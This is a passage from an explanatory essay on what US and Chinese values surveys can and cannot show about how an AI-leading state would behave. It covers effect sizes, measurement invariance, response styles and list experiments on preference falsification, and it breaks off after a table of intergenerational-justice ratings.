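# What cross-national surveys of values can tell us about how states would use advanced AI

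## The question and the surveys that bear on it

In a cross-national values survey, researchers ask people in many countries the same questions and compare what they consider good or important. The largest of these surveys cover both the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries, and some people use the results to argue about which of the two should lead in AI. They argue that one country's people hold better values for the long run (for example, they care more about future generations or strangers), so a future shaped by that country's AI would be better than one shaped by the other's.

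Scholars were studying the values of rising powers before AI became a consideration. In *China as Number One?*, Zhong and Inglehart (2024) start from the possibility that China will replace the United States as the dominant power, and they use survey data to describe what Chinese people value. They also tabulate how many people prefer each country as the leading power. AI makes these values matter more, because a state that led in it might gain a larger and more lasting advantage than industry or arms alone could give.

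*Population values* are what the people of a country consider good or important, as researchers estimate it from representative samples. *Elite values* are what the people who make or strongly shape a state's decisions consider good or important. In China these people are above all the party leadership, and in the United States they are elected officials and their appointees. In both countries they probably also include the heads of the large AI companies. An *AI-empowered state* is one whose economic, military and administrative power depends largely on advanced AI. No state fits that description yet, so any claim about how one would behave is an extrapolation.

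### The steps from answers to action

The inference starts from survey answers and ends with the conduct of an AI-empowered state. It can fail at each step on the way.

1. The answers have to reflect what people really value. Respondents may misread a question, or give the reply that seems safe. The China Data Lab, a research group at the University of California San Diego, attaches a warning of this kind to *China from the Ground Up*, its series of surveys of about 1,000 people each: its Chinese respondents may favour answers that fit the regime's preferences.
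2. Elites have to share the population's values, at least roughly. Nobody picks ministers, generals or chief executives at random from the public. The economist Robin Hanson, in *World Value Drift*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, guesses that elites around the world sit much closer to the rich Western trend in values than their publics do.
3. The state has to act on those values. Leaders who sincerely care about the year 2200 still have rivals, budgets and crises to deal with this year.
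4. The pattern has to hold once the state has advanced AI. Everything we know about how governments treat public opinion comes from governments that needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies.

Even modest losses compound over four steps. If each step preserved 70 percent of a gap between two publics (an invented figure), about 24 percent of the gap would remain at the end (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). And if one step reverses the gap, because the elites of the more caring public happen to care less than the other country's elites, the conclusion reverses too.

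That arithmetic slightly understates the strength of the inference, because not every step has to hold. A public can get its way through leaders who share its values, or through leaders who don't but fear losing office. If the second route works well, a gap between the values of elites and the public matters less. But advanced AI seems more likely to weaken this route than the first, if it leaves rulers less dependent on the people they rule.

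States can also influence their publics' values. In the preface to *China as Number One?*, Mary Gallagher and Yang Zhong describe Xi Jinping's government as more capable of controlling society than its predecessors, and more ambitious about moving China away from convergence with the West's "postmaterialist" values (openness, tolerance, equality). When a government helps shape its public's values, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the public influences the government.

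The two states may still behave differently because of their courts, parties or constitutions, whatever their publics value. Someone who entirely rejects the inference from surveys could still have good reasons to prefer that one of them lead.

### Why these values, and which scores count as good

The discussion usually focuses on three kinds of value: concern for the future, the breadth of the moral circle (the beings whose interests a person thinks matter morally), and the balance between liberty and collective welfare.

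Concern for the future bears most directly on how states would use advanced AI. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues point out in *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale* that many threats to human survival may harm only later generations, so people who count only the living have little reason to support protection against them. Likewise, a state that counts only the living has little reason to spend another two years making a powerful AI system safe before deploying it, if most of the possible harm lies far ahead. Syropoulos and colleagues divide longtermism, the philosophical view that protecting the distant future is a moral duty, into the beliefs that future people deserve consideration, that we have a responsibility towards them, and that our actions can help them. The third belief is easy to overlook, but a public could care a great deal about its descendants and still do nothing because it thinks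 nothing will work.

The moral circle matters because a leading AI power would make decisions affecting many who have no say in them: foreigners, animals, and perhaps AI systems, if any of them turn out to have experiences. A state with a narrow moral circle would ignore those interests, and if it were powerful enough, others might be unable to make it consider them.

The main argument for liberty is that a society whose people can dissent, publish and leave has some way of discovering that its long-term plans are bad. The long-term argument for collective welfare is that somebody has to restrain private actors who would impose large risks on everyone else, which may be hard if the public accepts no limits on individual choice. Which argument weighs more depends on whether one expects the worst outcomes to come from an overbearing state or from a failure to coordinate.

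So the word "better" in the inference needs defending before any data come in. Universalism is the degree to which a person treats strangers and members of their own groups alike. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) opens with two opposing quotations about it. The philosopher Peter Singer welcomes a circle of altruism that has widened from family and tribe towards all human beings, while Theresa May, then the British prime minister, says that a citizen of the world is "a citizen of nowhere". A survey can establish which public is more universalist, but the inference also needs the premise that more universalism is better, and readers who side with May will assume the opposite. Universalism may also be self-defeating, because universalists in the paper's global sample more often favoured a weaker military. Some would call that preference a virtue, and others would think it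 likely to lose a state its lead.

Hanson's disagreement is more fundamental. He was commenting on a study of four decades of survey answers, which found that rich Western countries had grown more permissive on matters such as divorce and homosexuality while Asia and Africa had changed little. Because he thinks the world has too little variety in its values and too little selection among cultures, he called this "mildly good news", though many Western readers would regret it. On a view like his, the spread of any one country's values across the world would be a loss, and a ranking of countries by the quality of their values would not reflect that loss.

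People also differ over how far concern for the future should go. A critic may fear that it justifies sacrificing people now alive. Syropoulos and colleagues hold that longtermism does not require harming anyone today, so they expected their scale to be only weakly related to a willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Two people could therefore accept the same survey score as accurate and still interpret it in opposite ways.

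### The instruments

Most of the evidence on these values comes from six instruments. Three are large surveys of national populations, and three are psychological scales, which researchers usually develop using volunteers.

| Instrument | Who takes part | How and when | A sample question (shortened) | China and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey (WVS), wave 7 | 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories; probability samples of adults | Mostly face to face, 2017–2023 | If there were greater respect for authority, would that be good, bad, or don't you mind? | Both |
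| Global Preferences Survey | About 80,000 people in 76 countries; representative samples | Through the Gallup World Poll, 2012 | How willing are you to give up something good for you today to benefit more later? | Both |
| Global Universalism Survey | 63,788 people in 60 countries; representative samples | By telephone, except in India and Pakistan; September 2020 to February 2021 | How much of $1,000 would you give to a friend, if the rest goes to a stranger from your country? | Both |
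| Moral Expansiveness Scale | At first mainly American volunteers | Online questionnaire, published 2016 | How much moral concern do you owe to this being (a chimpanzee, for example)? | United States; no Chinese sample in the original studies |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 | Online panels, with 19 countries in the main comparison | Published 2023 | How well does this describe you: obedience to parents is an important virtue? | United States in a separate sample; China not in the main comparison |
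| Longtermism Beliefs Scale | 4,878 people over six studies | First study through Prolific, a website that pays research participants; around 2023 | Do you agree that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority? | United States only |

The World Values Survey is the oldest and broadest. Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, founded it in 1981, and its waves have reached more than 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Its questions range from religion to corruption. In one that bears on liberty, respondents pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home from a list of eleven that includes independence, imagination and obedience. The survey requires probability samples, in which chance decides who takes part, and its target for large and diverse countries such as China and the United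 States is an effective sample of at least 1,500. A sample of that size has a margin of error of at most about 2.5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The actual files are larger, with 3,036 Chinese respondents in the World Values Survey (2023) file and 2,596 Americans in the World Values Survey (2024) file, so sampling error is the smallest problem in comparing the two countries.

The Global Preferences Survey, by the economist Armin Falk and colleagues, measures traits that economists use to explain behaviour, such as patience, trust and attitudes to risk. Patience here means a willingness to give up something now for a larger benefit to oneself later. This is different from concern for future generations, since a patient person may be saving for a comfortable old age without any thought for people born later. Syropoulos and colleagues similarly argue that two older psychological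 scales, one on the future consequences of one's actions and one on the wish to leave a legacy, do not isolate impartial concern for future generations.

In the Global Universalism Survey by Cappelen and colleagues, interviewers ask respondents to imagine dividing $1,000 (or a comparable sum in local currency, scaled to national income) between two people with the same standard of living. One belongs to one of the respondent's own groups, such as family, neighbours or co-religionists, and the other is a random stranger from the same country. A further question asks them to divide the money between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world. Respondents cannot keep any of the money, so their answers measure partiality rather than generosity, and those who always split the sum evenly count as fully universalist. Because the money is hypothetical, the answers may not match real behaviour,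 but people with higher scores were also more likely to report having recently helped a stranger.

The Moral Expansiveness Scale covers much more of the moral circle. Respondents rate how much moral concern they owe to each of 30 kinds of beings and things, from relatives to animals and plants, on a four-level scale of 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 90. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 has 36 statements on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (that rewards should match effort or merit), loyalty, authority and purity. It bears on liberty mostly by measuring how much weight people give to authority and the group, which can compete with liberty.

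The Longtermism Beliefs Scale looks like the best fit for the long-run question. Syropoulos and colleagues wrote 20 statements from popular books on longtermism, kept 17, added 11 produced with ChatGPT, and then cut the 28 to seven that were statistically consistent with one another. In later studies they asked people to respond with several points in the future in mind, to see whether agreement weakens as the point gets more distant. But they had no Chinese sample, and their American samples lean Democratic. Across the six studies, 2,204 participants called themselves Democrats and 906 Republicans, a much wider gap than in any recent American election. Researchers can use the scale to study how a person's beliefs about the future relate to one another, but they can't yet use it to rank the two countries.

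All three surveys with representative samples in both countries measure concern for future generations indirectly, and the scale that measures it directly has never been used to compare the two publics.

### How recent the data are

Wave 7 is still the newest World Values Survey wave with public data. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* records a final update in April 2024 that added India and Uzbekistan. In July 2026, the download menu on the World Values Survey's *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)* page listed nothing later. Wave 8 began in January 2024, and the organisers planned to finish it in 2026. In a call for new research teams, the World Values Survey (2025) named the United States, but not mainland China, among the countries where fieldwork was under way or due soon. Each national team has to raise the money for its own fieldwork, so a country can drop out if its team finds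 no funder. The teams see the new data before the public does.

For now, the comparison rests on surveys of Americans in April and May 2017 and of Chinese people between July and October 2018. These dates come from the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* documentation published by GESIS, the German archive that helps maintain the files. Both surveys predate the Covid-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. Some values change only over generations, but according to Gallagher and Zhong, Inglehart himself thought that attachment to democracy can shift quickly when world conditions change.

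The surveys in the two countries also used different methods. Americans answered online or by telephone. The World Values Survey credits the Chinese fieldwork to a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and its interviewers met respondents in person. (GESIS lists paper forms and the World Database of Happiness' *European/World Values Survey (2021)* (2021) lists computers, but both record that an interviewer was present.) The World Values Survey questionnaire instructions require interviewers to promise anonymity, carry letters of permission from local authorities where necessary, and note the household's address for quality checks even if the respondent declines to give a name. Some of the gap between Chinese and American answers about respect for authority may arise because Chinese respondents were talking to a visitor who knew where they lived, while Americans could answer on a screen.

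## Comparing answers across countries

Even if interviewers had used the same method in both countries, a gap between the Chinese and American averages would mean little by itself. Researchers would have to compare it with the disagreement within each country, and check whether both groups understood the questions the same way and answered honestly.

### The size of a difference

Surveys use different scales, so researchers convert differences between countries into a common unit, the *standardised difference*, usually written *d*. It is the gap between two countries' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' answers spread around their average. For comparison, the height difference between men and women in the same country is typically a *d* of between 1.5 and 2.

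The *between-country share*, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, is the fraction of the variation in answers across all the countries in a survey that lies between countries rather than among the people within them. It ranges from zero, when every country has the same average, to one, when everybody within a country gives the same answer.

*Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) reports students' scores on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which runs from 0 to 90, in several dozen countries. The standard deviation was 13.2 points, and differences between countries accounted for about 4 percent of the variance.

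1. Squaring the standard deviation gives a total variance of 174. Four percent of that is about 7, and the square root of 7 is about 2.6, so the country averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points.
2. A country one such deviation above the overall average and a country one below it differ by about 5.3 points.
3. The other 96 percent of the variance lies within countries, which makes the standard deviation among compatriots about 12.9. The standardised difference between the two countries is therefore 5.3 / 12.9, or about 0.41.
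4. Now pick one person at random from each country. The gap between them averages 5.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 18 (12.9 × √2). If scores follow a bell curve, the person from the higher country comes out ahead about 61 percent of the time.

A gap of this size is nearly useless for predicting what any individual thinks, since a coin toss would already be right 50 percent of the time. Two people from the same country differ by about 14.6 points on average, almost three times the gap between the two countries.

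Small gaps between countries can still matter a great deal when many people decide something together. Suppose both countries hold a referendum on a costly protection for animals, and everyone who scores above the overall average votes for it. It would pass with 58 percent in the higher-scoring country and fail with 42 percent in the lower-scoring one. The relative gap is also larger at the extremes. About 5 percent of people in the higher-scoring country would score above 70, compared with 2 percent in the lower-scoring one, so the higher-scoring country would have roughly two and a half times as many people of the kind who might start a campaign. But if a handful of people decide how a state uses its AI, who those individuals are probably matters more than which of the two countries they come from.

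Statistical significance is a poor guide to how much two countries differ, because it depends on the number of respondents as well as the size of the gap. If the Chinese and American respondents in the latest World Values Survey files were simple random samples, a standardised difference of about 0.05 would be statistically significant by the usual test. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country would outscore one from the lower-scoring country less than 52 percent of the time.

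### Cultural distance

*Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) uses a single number to measure how much two countries differ in their survey answers. The number is the fixation index, which geneticists use to measure how far two populations have diverged. The paper treats each survey question as a location in the genome and each answer as a gene variant.

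For one question, let *H*<sub>T</sub> be the chance that two people drawn from the two countries' pooled populations give different answers, and *H*<sub>g</sub> the chance that two people from the same country do. The distance is (*H*<sub>T</sub> − *H*<sub>g</sub>) / *H*<sub>T</sub>. If two thirds of one country and one third of the other say yes, two people from the pool give different answers 50 percent of the time and two people from the same country 44 percent of the time, so the distance is 0.11. The distance would be zero if answers split the same way in both countries, and one if everyone in one country said yes and everyone in the other said no. The overall figure is the average over many questions, and is in effect a between-country share for only two countries.

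Muthukrishna and colleagues used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries to estimate the distance between the United States and China at 0.150 (95 percent confidence interval 0.146 to 0.155). By the definition above, that would correspond to about 69 percent of people in one country and 31 percent in the other answering yes to a single yes-or-no question. The United States is much closer to Canada (0.026), somewhat closer to Japan (0.115) and much further from Egypt (0.234). Fourteen countries in the table are further from the United States than China is. China's smallest distance is to Vietnam (0.057). The regions of China differ from one another by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.01 for those of the United States, so a national average hides more variation in China.

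The two countries are fairly far apart overall, but the distance between them is little help in deciding which should lead in AI. It doesn't show which way they differ. It also combines religion, family life, politics and everyday behaviour, and two publics could be far apart on churchgoing but close together on what they owe to future generations. The answers come from the survey's 2005–2009 and 2010–2014 waves, so they are older than the ones in the current files. Calculating the distance for a chosen group of questions is more useful here. *Machine Learning Culture* describes another way to find out where the difference lies, which is to train a classifier to predict a respondent's country from the answers, treat its accuracy as the distance, and look at which questions improve its accuracy most.

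### Whether the questions measure the same thing

All of this arithmetic takes for granted that a given score means the same thing in both countries. *Measurement invariance* is the condition that it does, because the questions measure the same thing on the same scale everywhere. Nobody observes a value directly. Researchers infer it from the answers to several questions, and they assume that each answer depends on the value like this:

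answer = τ + λ × value + error

Here the loading λ is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit, and the intercept τ is the average answer of people who score zero on the value. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (Sokolov, 2021) explains the three levels of invariance that researchers usually test.

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What one may then compare |
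|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with the value | Little beyond the structure of the value |
| Metric | Also the loadings (λ) | How the value relates to other things, such as education |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (τ) | National averages |

When a survey has metric but not scalar invariance across two countries, researchers can compare differences within each country but not the countries' average scores. Similarly, a rise of ten degrees is the same in Celsius and Kelvin, but a reading of 20 is a different temperature on each scale. Suppose that people in one country, out of politeness, answer a question about respect for authority one point higher than people elsewhere who have exactly the same attitude. This raises the question's intercept in that country but leaves its loading unchanged, so the survey will show a one-point gap in values that doesn't exist.

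To test for invariance, researchers first fit the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country. They then require the loadings, and next the intercepts, to be equal across countries, and check how much worse the model fits. When a survey covers dozens of countries, the scalar test often fails, but that needn't rule out comparison. Some methodologists argue that the resulting bias is often too small to change the conclusions. More lenient methods also allow small differences between countries' loadings and intercepts, as long as they mostly cancel out. Researchers have used one of these methods to defend comparisons of 19 basic values across countries and of attitudes to immigration across Europe.

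Comparing only China and the United States is also less demanding, because the questions have to work the same way in two countries rather than 60. The two may be comparable even if the questions fail a comparability test across the whole World Values Survey, but after such a failure, somebody should test the pair before ranking them.

### The dispute over emancipative values

Political scientists have argued about these tests for a decade, mostly over Christian Welzel's index of *emancipative values*. The index combines twelve World Values Survey questions, three each on autonomy, equality, free choice and the public's voice. Scholars use it to explain why some countries are more democratic than others, and anyone comparing how much Chinese and American people value liberty is likely to come across it.

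Alemán and Woods (2016) tested a closely related index, which measures self-expression values. Sokolov cites their result as one of several findings that the survey's measures are often not comparable across countries. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls that he and a colleague had earlier tried roughly the same thing, but their models produced no solution because the countries differed too much.

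Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested Welzel's index using surveys of 99 countries from 1995 to 2014. Many questions were only weakly related to the component they belong to, including most of those on the public's voice. One standard measure of fit was good and another was poor, so Sokolov concluded that the model was clearly misspecified, though not hopeless. The index also failed the configural test, which means the twelve questions don't group together in the same way in every country. Finally, he found that the index mixes several values, each with its own relation to democracy.

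Welzel rejects the standard behind these tests. *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Rudnev 2016) reproduces his reply in full. In it, he complains that scholars who care only about internal coherence throw out indices with strong "external linkages", meaning correlations with the things the index ought to correlate with. He thinks of emancipative values as a *formative* measure, one whose components define it. A price index is formative in this sense, because bread and rent both belong in it whether or not their prices rise together. The usual tests assume a *reflective* measure, in which one underlying attitude produces all the answers, so the answers should move together.

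*Non-Invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) adds that the tests can fail for purely arithmetical reasons. Survey scales have a top and a bottom, and when a country's average is close to either, the answers have little room to vary together. In a hypothetical survey with two yes-or-no questions, if half of the people say yes to each, the correlation between the two can be as high as 1. If half say yes to one and 90 percent say yes to the other, it can't exceed 0.33, however well everyone understood both. Countries with different averages will therefore tend to fail the test even if their people read the questions identically. The paper concludes that failing the test doesn't prove that the questions meant different things to people in different countries, and doesn't affect how well an index predicts other things.

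The same journal issue carried two replies. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) object that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative, and that anyone who checks an index against outside variables has already assumed that its scores are comparable. They also give two examples in which ignoring the problem would lead researchers to distorted conclusions. One of the co-authors, Bengt Muthén, helped develop some of the more lenient tests. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) share Welzel's dislike of relying narrowly on one statistical tool, but they don't accept that good external correlations rule out bias. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered both replies in *Against the Mainstream* with what they describe as a mathematical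 proof of the point about closed scales.

Sokolov's simulations pose a problem for Welzel's argument because they show that a bias shared by everyone in a country can strengthen the correlation between the national averages of two attitudes. For example, if people in some countries tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, those countries will score high on both attitudes, and the index will appear to be strongly linked to other measures.

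The critics seem to have the stronger argument about ranking two particular countries. Welzel is defending a pattern across nearly a hundred countries, which can survive errors in many of them. A comparison of China with the United States uses only two of those countries, so an error in either directly affects the result. But Welzel is right that a failed test doesn't show that the Chinese and American averages are wrong, or in which direction. Since we don't know whether they are, it's safer to compare the components, or single questions with a concrete meaning, than the composite score.

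The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. In his 2021 article, Sokolov examined what people in 60 countries understand by democracy. One of his two measures records authoritarian notions of democracy, such as the belief that military or religious rule is an essential feature of it. That measure failed even the configural test, but he still thought it usable as a formative measure. His example also shows why it matters what respondents mean by democracy. In most autocracies where large majorities say they support democracy, part of what they support is something few political scientists would call democracy.

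### Answering habits and unrepresentative samples

A *response style* is a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the question. Some people prefer the ends of a scale, others avoid them, and others tend to agree with whatever they hear. If these habits differ between countries, they create differences in the average answers. Suppose 80 percent of people in each of two countries agree with a statement and 20 percent disagree, on a scale from 1 to 5. If people in one country choose only the extremes (5 or 1), the average there is 4.2, and if people in the other choose only the moderate answers (4 or 2), it is 3.6.

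One remedy is to ignore how strongly people agree or disagree. Before calculating distances, Muthukrishna and colleagues merged "very important" with "rather important", and merged the two negative answers. In the example above, this would remove the false gap. It would also remove a real gap if people in one country held the same opinion more strongly, and Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these cases apart. Another remedy is to express each answer relative to that person's average answer. This works well for finding out what people rank highest, but it can't show that one public cares more about everything.

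The *reference-group effect* is harder to correct. People tend to rate themselves by comparison with those around them. A man of average Dutch height may call himself average in the Netherlands but tall in Indonesia. Similarly, someone who saves a lot may report being only moderately willing to wait if nearly everyone in their country saves diligently. The effect usually makes countries look more alike than they are, so two similar averages are weak evidence of similar values. It should be strongest for questions such as "how willing are you to...?", which the Global Preferences Survey uses, and weaker where respondents name an amount, as when they divide $1,000 in the Global Universalism Survey.

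The results also depend on who is surveyed. Participants in Kirkland and colleagues' research averaged 21.6 years old and came from 41 universities. Students may be more alike across countries than older people are, in which case the between-country share of 4 percent is too low for whole populations. Students may also differ from their compatriots more in some countries than in others, which could make even the ranking of countries wrong.

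Online panels have similar problems. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2. The average Chinese profile resembled individual Americans' answers slightly more than it resembled individual Chinese people's answers. The paper also analysed 19 World Values Survey questions about which acts are justifiable, using that survey's much larger national samples, and there each public resembled its own average more, as one would expect. Chinese participants may disagree with one another more about the first set of questions, or the online panel may represent the Chinese public poorly. Either way, answers from a few hundred people online are weak evidence of what more than a billion people value.

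### Sincerity and list experiments

*Preference falsification* means stating a view one doesn't hold because one's real view seems unsafe or unwelcome. Political scientists studying China have tried to measure it with list experiments, in which respondents don't have to reveal their opinion on the sensitive question.

The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups, gives each group a list of statements, and asks only *how many* they agree with. The control group might see four harmless statements, and the treatment group the same four plus "I trust the central government". If the control group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.8, the extra 0.7 must come from the added statement, so about 70 percent of people agree with it. If 90 percent say they trust the government when an interviewer asks them directly, the direct question overstates trust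 by 20 points.

The method works only if the list hides each person's answer to the sensitive statement. Someone who agrees with all five statements reveals that they agree with the sensitive one, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them. The method is also imprecise, because people's answers to the harmless statements vary, which adds noise. With 800 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of one statement, the estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

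Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 Chinese adults online between April and June 2018. They asked respondents how many items on a list they trusted. The harmless list contained neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. One group's list also included "the central government", and another's also included their city or county government. A separate list included the removal of the presidential term limit in March 2018. Nicholson and Huang weighted the answers to match internet users in a large national survey.

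They also report earlier results. Tang put a list experiment in the 2012–13 Chinese World Values Survey, which interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face, and found that direct questions overstated trust in the central government by only 4 points. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) found a gap of 25 points in an online sample, and Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) found a gap of 28 points.

Two more online surveys, in June and November 2020, each had about 2,000 Chinese respondents and used quotas to match the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. Their lists had three harmless statements, which researchers worded so that nobody could check the answers.

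| Survey | Statement | Agree when asked directly (%) | Agree by list (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 2012–13 (Tang) | Trust the central government | 92 | 88 | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust the central government | 90.4 | 76.7 | 13.7 |
| | Trust the local government | 72.3 | 67.0 | 5.3 |
| | Support removing the term limit | 59.6 | 37.0 | 22.6 |
| Online surveys, 2020 | Support Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95 | 65–70 | 25–30 |
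| | China's system of government is best | 85–89 | just over 50 | about 35 |

The figures for the term limit exclude people who chose a neutral answer. The list estimates are uncertain enough that majority support on the term limit question and majority distrust of local government both remain possible. In the 2020 surveys, the share who would not protest because they feared the consequences was 8 percent when people were asked directly and nearly 40 percent by the list method.

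Tang's small gap is the only one of these from a nationally representative sample, and it comes from the World Values Survey itself, but his design didn't protect people well enough for this to be reassuring. Some statements on his list were facts that others could verify, such as going to a sports match every week, and interviewers in China have seen respondents count the items on their fingers. The political climate may also have changed since 2012. People may hide their views even in the online surveys, which offer more privacy from an interviewer but perhaps not from the state. Direct questions probably overstate support for the Chinese government by 5 to 35 points, depending on the question, but a majority still appears to trust the central government after any of these corrections.

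Fear only partly explains why people overstate their trust in government. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, people especially concerned with making a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. People with high incomes overstated it too, while those with low incomes didn't, perhaps because wealthier people have more to lose. Falsification also changes with events. A political purge hit Shanghai in 2006 during a nationwide survey. Expressed support among respondents there rose sharply, while an indirect measure of their actual support fell.

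Some evidence suggests, however, that people in many authoritarian countries don't find questions about their regime very frightening. *In Search of Self-Censorship* compares how often people skip these questions with how often they skip harmless ones. In many authoritarian countries, the difference is no larger than in democracies. But it is larger under regimes where nobody can compete for the top office in an election, including China's. This method also can't detect people who lie instead of skipping a question.

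All of these experiments concern the government and its leaders. None of them measured how much people care about future generations, strangers or animals, and Chinese respondents probably have little reason to fear answering those questions honestly. People in both countries may exaggerate how much they care in order to look kind, but if they exaggerate equally, the difference between the countries stays the same. Fear is more likely to affect answers about liberty, authority and protest. If 80 percent of Chinese and 30 percent of American respondents endorsed some statement about obeying the government, subtracting 35 points from the Chinese figure to correct for this would still leave it higher. If the gap were only 20 points, the same correction could reverse it.

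Some political questions in wave 7 of the World Values Survey have no Chinese answers. Haslett and colleagues mention questions about security and political regimes as examples, and they used the 19 questions on justifiable acts instead. The Chinese survey of 2018 did ask about some political subjects, including confidence in the national government (94.6 percent had a great deal or quite a lot). But the missing questions matter for comparing attitudes to liberty, and an index calculated without them is not the same measure as the index for other countries. It is therefore only safe to use a question after counting the Chinese answers to it.

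### A checklist

Anyone who meets a claim that one public holds better values than another can ask:

- How large is the standardised difference, and how often would a random person from one country outscore a random person from the other?
- Did national samples answer the questions, or students and online volunteers?
- Did people in both countries answer every question in the index?
- Has anyone tested scalar invariance for these two countries, and not only for the whole survey?
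- Do the separate questions point the same way as the composite score?
- Does the gap remain if one counts only agreement and disagreement?
- Could an honest answer get someone into trouble in one of the countries, and would the gap survive a correction of 5 to 35 points?

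## How much publics care about people of the future

A public can look future-oriented in a survey for several reasons. People may be patient about their own lives. They may admire thrift and perseverance, and want children to learn both. They may worry about their own grandchildren. Or they may care about everyone who will live later, including the descendants of foreigners. The argument about AI depends on this last kind of concern, or something close to it, and it's the hardest of the four to find good data on.

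People can easily have one of these attitudes without the others. Someone who spends his wages within a week may still want his government to bury nuclear waste where it will still be safe in 10,000 years.

### Patience and thrift

Americans appear to be more patient than Chinese people. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) uses the Global Preferences Survey to score each country's patience relative to a world average of zero, in standard deviations among individuals worldwide. According to Science Focus' *Top 10*, Sweden scored highest (1.07), followed by the Netherlands (0.95) and the United States (0.81). The United Kingdom came tenth with 0.54. China took part but didn't make the top ten, so the American lead over China is at least 0.27. This means a randomly chosen American would be more patient than a randomly chosen Chinese person at least 57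 percent of the time.

These scores come from questions about the respondent's own gains, such as whether they would prefer a payment today or a larger one in 12 months. Anyone who needs the money for rent, or doubts that the larger payment will arrive, has good reason to take the smaller one. The ten most patient countries are all rich. Falk and colleagues found that patience varies with income per head across countries, and with how much individuals save within them. Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) gave people in 61 countries similar choices and found that their answers also varied with economic inequality and their country's financial circumstances. Chinese incomes have risen a lot since Falk's team collected their data in 2012, so the gap may be smaller today.

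The ranking reverses on measures of thrift. China scores far above the United States on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's index of *long-term orientation*, his term for a group of virtues that includes thrift and perseverance. A later version of the index uses World Values Survey answers, including whether people name thrift as an important quality for children to learn.

The two rankings are compatible, because one reflects what people say they would do with an offer of money and the other what they say they admire. Parents who can't count on a pension have good reason to teach their children to save, and may also have good reason to take cash when it is offered. But an author can make either public look more far-sighted by citing only the ranking that favors it, and neither ranking shows how much anyone cares about people born in 2200.

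### What Chinese and American respondents think they owe to later generations

*Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful direct comparison. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers surveyed 3,619 people online in seven countries, including 494 Americans and 498 Chinese. Respondents rated twelve principles about what people today owe to future generations, on a scale from 0 ("highly inappropriate") to 6 ("very appropriate"). Some principles come from Western political philosophy. The researchers added others, on authority and purity, because they worried that a purely Western list would miss what people elsewhere care about.

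| Principle (shortened) | United States | China | France | Japan | India | UAE | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nature and society clean for future people | 4.87 | 5.28 | 5.18 | 4.68 | 5.39 | 5.49 | 5.51 |
| Avoid harming them | 4.95 | 4.90 | 4.97 | 4.65 | 5.22 | 5.46 | 5.46 |
| Don't cause the end of humanity and civilization | 4.91 | 5.21 | 5.01 | 4.60 | 5.13 | 5.25 | 5.27 |
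| Love them and promote their well-being | 4.88 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 4.32 | 5.31 | 5.29 | 5.46 |
| Develop and pass on the civilization we inherited | 4.82 | 5.16 | 4.86 | 4.54 | 5.29 | 5.34 | 5.25 |
| Treat them as members of our own community | 4.82 | 5.10 | 4.84 | 4.42 | 5.26 | 5.24 | 5.36 |
| Act so that they will judge us right and good | 4.69 | 5.06 | 4.65 | 4.15 | 5.16 | 5.36 | 5.20 |
| Ensure them at least a satisfactory life | 4.78 | 4.92 | 4.76 | 4.20 | 5.13 | 5.21 | 5.20 |
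| Manage the world well for the authority that entrusted it to us | 4.67 | 4.84 | 4.60 | 4.17 | 5.18 | 5.29 | 5.27 |
| Maximize the total well-being of present and future people | 4.65 | 4.86 | 4.66 | 4.19 | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.07 |
| Don't disadvantage them without good reason | 4.47 | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.36 | 5.02 | 5.19 | 5.02 |
| Ensure that they are as well off as we are | 4.72 | 4.69 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.06 | 5.05 | 4.84 |
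| Average | 4.77 | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 5.19 | 5.28 | 5.24 |

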